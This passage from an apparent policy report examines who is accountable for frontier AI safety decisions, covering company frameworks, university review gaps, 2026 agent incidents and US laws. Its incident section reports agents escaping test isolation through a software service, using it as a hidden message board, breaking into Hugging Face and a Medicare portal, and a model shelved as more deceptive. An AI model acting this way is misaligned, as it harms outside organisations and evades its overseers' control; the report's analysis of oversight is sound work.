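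Another clause avoids this problem. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers models above a certain capability threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report leaves out too much, and the same wording would have worked for "major role".

Employees can report possible violations of the policy, anonymously if they like. Their choice of recipients must include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to him. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not an investigation supported them, and must hear promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. The policy includes a promise of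 protection from retaliation for people who make reports.

Anthropic's clause is better than what most of the officials in other fields have. The select agent rules give staff a government hotline, but they don't cover what an employer should do with a complaint about its own Responsible Official. Anthropic's clause, however, doesn't require the officer to step aside while under investigation, and it doesn't name the investigator.

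Employees can also check the reports themselves. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted Risk Report, or roughly one in 26, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 by thezvi's account. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the unredacted version. They now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company has grown.

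Outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, are another check. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer and has been able to request a review. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report by the time the reviewer gets it, so the reviewer can embarrass them but can't delay anything. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board considers the report.

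In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models did not yet require an outside review and that it was running pilots. Outsiders have since examined its reasoning. A heading in thezvi's October post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the conclusion of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saying that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. One would hope for this from a reviewer, since an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left out the criticism.

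Finally, about once a year, Anthropic pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could establish that the officer read the internal criticism before he approved a report, but not whether he was right to approve it. The Responsible Official for select agents likewise answers largely for whether procedures were followed.

### What happened when Anthropic broke its own policy

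After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic published a list of four shortfalls in October 2024, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed some of its tests of autonomous behaviour without updating the policy, though the old wording arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what the model could do. Tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had put anyone at much risk.

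Few companies publish this sort of list voluntarily, and the shortfalls look small. In response to them, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording, and dropped the firm requirement for a safety margin because nobody could measure it reliably. It started tracking the gaps only in response to the incomplete tests. Each change may have been sensible, since a rushed test is less useful than a careful one. Still, an official who can propose changes to the rule he has just broken is in a more comfortable position than the virologist, who can't. No one is named in the list as responsible for a shortfall.

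The largest change to the policy came in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The new version replaced that commitment with the Risk Reports and goals that the company would grade itself on. It kept a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic clearly led its competitors, or if they all had strong safeguards that it lacked. Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

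Kaplan defended the change in public. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may be right, but proposing changes was also part of his job. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

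Under the old policy, anyone could ask the officer whether a model had reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. If it had and they weren't, the company had to stop. Now the company must make a good argument that the benefits justify the risks. It's much harder to catch someone failing that standard, so the officer is less accountable even though he has kept all his powers.

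### How the other companies decide

Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. Before that decision, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, so the chief executive or other company leaders choose the people who might advise him against a launch.

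OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, a title similar to that of Anthropic's officer. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, seeking someone to be directly responsible for building its tests, its models of possible threats and its safeguards. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic the following February. The job is large, but OpenAI's framework leaves the release decision with the chief executive. The head of preparedness should have to explain a badly designed test, but the chief executive has to explain why the company released a model despite bad results from a sound one.

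Above both of them is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and the 2025 framework allows the board to reverse a decision by management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The other members named in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had sat on an earlier version of the committee but left. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, this committee can act on a particular model without first replacing directors. Its weakness is that part-time directors learn about a model mainly from the managers who want to release it.

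Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its February 2025 framework has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the company's plan when a model comes near a dangerous level of capability, and it gives three councils as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior manager, co-chaired another in 2025. An investigator would therefore have people to call, but since the three councils are only examples, she would have to find out which body had made the decision before dealing with the problem of many hands.

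Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates make the final decision on a recommendation to deploy. Delegation is sensible in a company with so many products, but it can leave an executive accountable for a decision she never saw, or a junior delegate accountable for a deployment she had little power to refuse.

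Amazon published its framework in the same month. If tests find that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the results go to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before they decide whether to launch. The list is a good one, because the chief security officer doesn't depend on the model's success and the vice-president can't later claim not to have been told. But sending the results to three people doesn't make any one of them responsible for acting on them.

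Meta's framework of February 2025 left the judgement to senior decision-makers without specifying their posts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its framework of August 2025 to give each main area of risk its own "risk owner". In principle, this is close to the British system of writing down which manager is responsible for what. An owner for cyberattacks and another for loss of control could each be asked a specific question. But a risk owner doesn't necessarily have the power to stop a release that would increase the risk.

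| Company | Who decides or answers | Person, post or committee? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Two posts |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The chief executive or a designee, on a group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | One post |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | One or more of several councils | Committee |
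| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Several posts |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Senior leaders; test results go to three specified posts | A group of managers |
| Meta (February 2025) | Senior decision-makers | An unspecified group |
| xAI (August 2025) | A planned owner for each area of risk | Several posts, for reducing risk |

None of these frameworks names the person who holds the post. This matters little for a chief executive, whom everyone can identify, but people outside the company would need help to identify a risk owner or an executive officer's delegate.

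Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone holding an official to the policy has to check which version applied when the official made the decision.

### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

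One criterion was whether the company had a dedicated risk officer at executive level. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies had not written down even a partial version of the role.

The study, published in December 2025, measures companies' written frameworks rather than their practices. A company would score zero if its framework didn't mention its powerful chief risk officer, but could score well by describing an officer whom everybody ignores. The scoring also rests on the assumption, taken from other industries, that such an officer is worth having. The evidence from those industries that naming an official reduces harm is more limited than one might expect.

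Even so, the count of zero is informative, because companies publish these frameworks partly to reassure outsiders, and one with an independent risk executive would have every reason to mention the role. The most likely explanation is that most of the companies had no such executive, or had not thought about whether the role mattered.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study came out, so its score would need updating. It has kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, but if Kaplan still holds the post, a strict assessor could reasonably object to calling him a *dedicated* officer.

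### What university committees cover

A computer scientist at the virologist's university wants to train an AI agent to find and exploit flaws in software, so that companies can repair their systems before criminals attack them. Criminals could use the same agent, which makes this dual-use research by any ordinary definition.

None of the following committees and officials has to consider whether a computer scientist should build an AI agent. The committee for research on people has no role because her project has no human subjects, which US rules define as living individuals whom a researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information she uses. The biosafety committee has no role because the project doesn't involve genes. The contact for gain-of-function research certifies applications in the life sciences. The official who decides misconduct cases might become involved if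 she fabricated her results and the Public Health Service had funded the work.

Suppose she adds a study in which 40 programmers try out the agent for an afternoon. The committee for research on people now has to review the study, including whether the programmers gave consent and whether she stores their data safely. But under the federal rules, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks. The committee might therefore spend a month reviewing whether the afternoon could be stressful for the volunteers, then approve the study without considering that the agent could shut down a hospital.

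The people who wrote the rules did this deliberately. They wanted committees to protect volunteers, not to veto research whose possible consequences they disliked, and a committee of doctors and local residents would be a poor judge of cybersecurity. But the rule leaves a gap that affects AI research more often than most medical research, because so much of the possible harm from AI falls on people who never took part in the research.

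Some AI research falls under existing committees. A trial of a diagnostic chatbot on patients needs committee review, as does training a model on identifiable medical records. Research on public text or photographs often doesn't need it, or qualifies for an exemption. Some biological modelling comes under the 2026 gain-of-function policy.

A committee can also review a relevant project but lack the authority to decide whether it goes ahead. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor. A faculty ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The university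 later said that this advice was not binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee planned to review such studies more strictly.

At an American university, a committee could have stopped the study by refusing to approve it, provided the federal rules applied. In Zurich, the researcher alone decided to go ahead and so answered for that decision.

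Stanford has tried to fill the gap left by the federal rules. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a panel that examines a project's possible effects on society as a whole. Researchers who apply to certain grant programmes must describe the risks to society and propose ways to reduce them. Faculty members from several disciplines then discuss the proposal with the researchers, who receive funding only once the review is complete. In its first year, the panel worked with a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded to a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project.

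Those figures are encouraging, but researchers whose funding depends on the panel may avoid criticizing it, and a change in design doesn't necessarily make a project safer. The panel also reviews only projects that apply for certain grants, so a professor who funds the same work with a gift from a company can skip it. And the panel has the most influence before a project is funded, while an AI project may become dangerous a year later, when a newer model makes the same agent far more capable.

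Many universities have also written AI policies or set up AI committees since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. These mostly deal with how staff and students use AI, such as whether a lecturer may paste student essays into a chatbot. Overseeing that use is a separate responsibility from overseeing AI research. A chief information officer who approves campus software has no particular reason to know which models the computer science department is training.

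Universities rarely have the computing power to train the most capable models from scratch. One argument for leaving things as they are is that this makes their research less dangerous than a frontier developer's, but it applies less to the computer scientist's agent, because she can adapt a capable model that a company has already released. A review of all AI research would also cover thousands of harmless projects, since half the departments on a campus now use machine learning for something. AI research has no agreed equivalent of the containment levels that sort biosafety projects, so a university that wanted to name an official would first have to decide which projects the official should review.

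## Who decided and who answered in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems while companies were training or testing the agents. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did in the largest case, but not of who at the company let the work continue. An executive answered publicly for a second case, but nothing published links him to the decisions that caused it.

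The table compares three incidents using the same questions. A question mark means the published accounts cited in this section do not contain the answer.

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's three breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who authorised the activity? | OpenAI, as routine testing; which person: ? | OpenAI, during training and evaluation; which person: ? | Anthropic, as testing; which person: ? |
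| Who could stop it? | Incident responders, in practice; who had the final say: ? | ? | ? |
| When did the company know? | A team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July | By 12 August | ? |
| When did it tell outsiders? | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The agency concerned on 10 September | The public on 30 July; the three organisations: ? |
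| Who answered publicly? | The company, in written reports | Jason Kwon, at a parliamentary hearing | The company |
| What followed? | Halted tests and delayed training; penalties for individuals: ? | An apology and plans for a new law; probably no penalty for OpenAI | ? |

### Hugging Face: who knew, and who could have stopped it

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It meant to confine the agents to isolated computers, but they escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

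OpenAI's technical report from August gives the times of individual break-ins to the minute, but is much vaguer about who was involved. In late May, "an internal team" saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not say whom they advised or whether anyone else made a decision.

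The advice may have looked reasonable at the time, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test could seem to be doing its job. But the responders had also found the message board, which nobody had meant the agents to have.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access and took the service offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of that response did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Other staff had found it at least eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

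As with CDC's contaminated flu virus in 2014, the people who knew did not tell the people in charge. A named official at OpenAI could have been as uninformed as those leaders unless someone had a duty to tell her. She would have been more useful on 7 July if restarting the tests had required her approval. She could have asked what else the agents had been doing, and the responders from 27 June could have told her.

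An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the company's connection to the breach on 20 July, and they told Hugging Face the same day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

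Most of the consequences that OpenAI describes affected models and schedules. It stopped the tests, delayed some training and, by 25 July, had halted all work with the research model that caused most of the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour in the incident, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers. But OpenAI is itself reviewing how its staff handled the earlier warnings. An outside review of the agents' behaviour can explain why they attacked Hugging Face, but it may not explain why the test was still running.

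Like the commission on the 2001 attacks, OpenAI describes failures without naming the people responsible. It is reasonable not to name an on-call engineer, who might face abuse and whose colleagues might become less willing to report mistakes. But OpenAI could have published the job title of whoever approved the restart.

OpenAI partly admits the problem in its plan, where it promises to clarify "decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected parties and approving a restart. It also has a new alarm system that pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas in June the test continued because nobody found a strong enough reason to stop it.

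OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test.

### Medicare: 29 days and a public inbox

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get the data it was looking for from one public body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 19 June Australian time. It copied non-public statistics and internal files, but apparently no personal information.

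Emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament show how news of the incident reached the government. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

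The government caused some of that delay, but OpenAI had better ways to reach it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks by then. It is not public whether Altman himself knew, who decided to wait, or who chose that inbox.

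OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours of making the connection, but did not tell Services Australia for a month. One likely reason is that Hugging Face already knew about its break-in and was looking for the culprit, while only OpenAI could decide when Australia would find out. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies have so far been free to decide whether to disclose such incidents. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI was sorting through billions of old test and training runs and wanted to be sure of its facts.

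Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised for the models' access to the sites and for OpenAI's response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him saying that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". He also told the committee that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information.

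The hearing meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability, since Kwon, a senior person at the company, explained its conduct to a committee that could question him. But nothing published shows that he approved the agent's work, could have stopped it, or chose when to notify Australia. He answered for the company as a whole, and the committee had no obvious power to penalise him. Thompson's worry about officials who publicly take responsibility but face no consequences seems to apply.

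The committee still got an explanation, and OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Kwon could also point to a change in practice. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that when OpenAI found that an agent had got into a database in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours. Australia was not a special case, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of the hearing, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

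So far, the legal response would affect only future offenders. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include a new regulator and compulsory reporting of incidents. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the breach unacceptable but also described it as minor. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for it.

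### Anthropic, and tests that a contractor runs

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's framework already provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, so creating the post was not enough to prevent the mistake. This is weak evidence against having such an officer, because none of the six duties in the company's policy requires the officer to check how staff set up each test. But it suggests that an official who reviews risk reports may never see errors in the testing itself.

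At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. However, Anthropic was checking its own records.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor runs the test, as in the Meta and Google cases involving Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Suppose a developer gives a contractor a model with its safeguards off, the contractor forgets to block one route to the internet, and the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer can say it never touched the test environment, and the contractor can say nobody warned it how capable the model was.

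The contractor should answer for the open route, because it built the environment and could have checked it. The developer should answer for handing over a dangerous model without finding out where it would run. British regulators reasoned similarly about outsourcing when they fined Carlos Abarca of TSB.

The contractor may know more about safe testing than its client does, which is an argument for giving it more of the responsibility. But a contractor that depends on a few large developers for its income may be reluctant to refuse a rushed test. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also cut off access faster than anyone else. Both companies therefore need someone with the authority to stop a test, and those two people need to be able to phone each other.

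In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would give its outside testers recommended security controls for risky tests. Recommending controls leaves open who must check that the testers follow them.

### Who decided to hold back?

OpenAI also stopped or delayed its own work several times. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

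OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Before staff could use a new version internally, it had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitoring also alerts people who can stop a task.

It is hard to tell who made these decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that "we" paused and restarted the training, and neither that post nor the one from 7 August names the person or committee that decided. Altman or his designee probably approved Astra's release, since OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to them. That inference is weaker for a training pause, which is not a release. OpenAI's technical report says the company's repairs after the Hugging Face breach went through its established safety governance,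 which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, but it does not say that either body ordered a halt.

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Days later, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to exceed its authorised tasks.

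Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. None of OpenAI's other decisions to hold back is as closely linked to a named person, but Jain may not have made this one. The public statements are consistent with Jain having the power to block the release against Altman's wishes, which would mean OpenAI has a powerful safety official. They are also consistent with Jain advising and Altman agreeing, in which case the outcome depended on Altman, and he might decide differently about the next model.

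An official whose only job was to approve releases would also have had no decision to make in the year's main incidents. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal too.

### Did the existing structures work?

OpenAI's leaders repeatedly halted valuable work, and no law appears to have forced them to. They held back a large training run for weeks. They also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Shelving Astra did less harm to the company because it had released two other models the week before and, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, had more on the way. Even so, a company that cared only about speed would probably have released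 Astra.

The main argument against this structure is that OpenAI acted too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The two-week pause came after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stricter monitoring also came after the Medicare breach, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed yet. A structure that stops work only after an outsider has been harmed is better than one that never stops it, but it did not prevent the harm to Hugging Face.

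Hindsight makes this criticism look stronger than it is, since OpenAI's staff presumably see many odd results that come to nothing. But that doesn't excuse the leaders for not knowing in July about the message board. The company already had that information and failed to pass it on, which is easier to fix than a failure to predict something new.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the structures can work, because the company acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. But it is one case, and outsiders can't see how bad the results were or whether anyone senior argued for a release. It also came after two months of bad publicity, which may have made caution unusually easy. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing a short log of each pause, listing the job title of whoever ordered it, the evidence they had, and who approved the restart.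 Very little of that would reveal how its models work.

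## Which laws and agreements require AI developers to name an accountable person?

Few laws or agreements would require OpenAI to publish the job title of whoever orders each pause, though it could choose to. Most of the rules for frontier developers call for a team, a committee or a written process. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to designate responsible senior staff and have a top executive sign a yearly statement, but the governor vetoed it. China requires companies to name someone responsible for their algorithms, but only for services that could influence the public, not for internal research.

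| Instrument | What the company must identify | Who could face a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord (September 2026) | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Nobody |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Senior personnel, and an executive who signs | The company; outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Senior personnel | The company |
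| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A process | The company |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A process | The company |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A board-level body, executives and an assurance function | The company, under the law behind the code |
| China's algorithm rules | A person responsible for algorithm security | The company; individuals under a separate law |
| UK private member's bill (not law) | A designated AI officer | Left to later regulations |

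### The White House accord: a team, an auditor and a committee

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

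The accord asks for four layers of protection. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure problems get fixed.

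These layers would have helped only partly with the Hugging Face breach. An internal team responsible for getting problems fixed might have overruled the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test in June. But if the team had agreed with them, the accord would not have required any particular team member to explain why. The board committee could be a good forum in Bovens's sense, but it has nobody in particular to question.

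Signing the accord doesn't make its six signatories accountable officials, because it gives them no personal duties. Sam Altman, who is accountable for OpenAI's releases under the company's own framework, didn't sign it.

The accord also has no legal force. Business Standard reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and that it doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times).

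The companies could still add a requirement to name an official, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on a job description for a safety officer seems much less risky than agreeing on how fast to train models, but cautious lawyers may advise against both.

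Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### SB 1047 and the shrinking penalty for a false signature

California came closer to requiring a named official. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Each developer would have had to make sure it followed its own safety plan, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

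"Senior personnel" could mean one vice-president or a dozen, and the bill didn't require the company to publish their names. It did include an unusual check against empty titles: from 2026, an outside auditor would have assessed the developer's controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment" of these people. A thorough auditor would ask whether they had the power to stop a training run and whether they had ever tried to use it.

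The bill also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. The statement had to assess the harm the model could do and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent it. It also had to describe how the signing officer had checked the company's compliance, including what she had read, what tests supported the statement and which outside experts she had relied on.

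This last requirement is the best idea in the bill. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to admit that to the attorney general or lie about it. The contact who certifies the virologist's application has no such duty, so she can sign without recording what she checked.

An early draft of the California bill called for an annual certification signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. By 5 June 2024, the bill explicitly required this certification to be made "under penalty of perjury". Perjury in California can carry up to four years in prison, but it requires a statement that the person knows to be false, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it.

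In August, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certification became a "statement of compliance" and that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would apply to it. That month's changes included some of Anthropic's suggestions, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

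Wiener's office argued that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. But the amendments Calvin lists would also limit civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If an executive signed a false statement that she had reviewed test results, and the model turned out to be harmless, it's hard to see which civil penalty in the amended bill would cover her lie.

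If the model caused harm, the company could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $400 million, the maximum penalties would have been $40 million for the first violation and $120 million for a later one. The final text set no specific penalty for the officer who signed, but it did set one for outside auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules.

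Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them, so the veto is little evidence for or against the signature.

### New York drops the clause and California leaves it out

New York's legislature passed similar wording in June 2025 in the first version of the RAISE Act, which required a large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

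Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows a newer California law. Developers must describe how they govern themselves but no longer have to designate an accountable person. The maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

New York followed California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as the stricter of the two. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to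 ensure implementation of these processes". DLA Piper (2025) lists this requirement alongside others, such as describing how the developer secures unreleased models and responds to safety incidents.

A company can meet this requirement by describing either a committee or a powerful safety officer. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If its framework says the safety officer must approve every release, and the chief executive releases a model over the officer's objection, the company has probably broken the law, even though the law doesn't require it to have a safety officer.

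This is useful, but it gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises only that "senior leaders" will review each release can hardly break its promise, while one that gives a named post a veto takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. The fine is also small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report certain dangers to the authorities. A safety officer doing the accountable official's job could therefore warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. But the law protects her only as a whistleblower, and doesn't stop the company from replacing her for repeatedly refusing approval.

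Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law, SB 53, against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. This is partly because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and the principles cover more than disclosure. Still, the finding seems fair for the clause that lets each company decide who, if anyone, is accountable.

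Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits in addition to the usual plans and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring. California's SB 53 requires no outside audit, so the public depends mostly on the company's own account of whether it follows its framework. *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes California's SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments. Crowell & Moring also report that new California laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

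### A federal bill could replace the state laws

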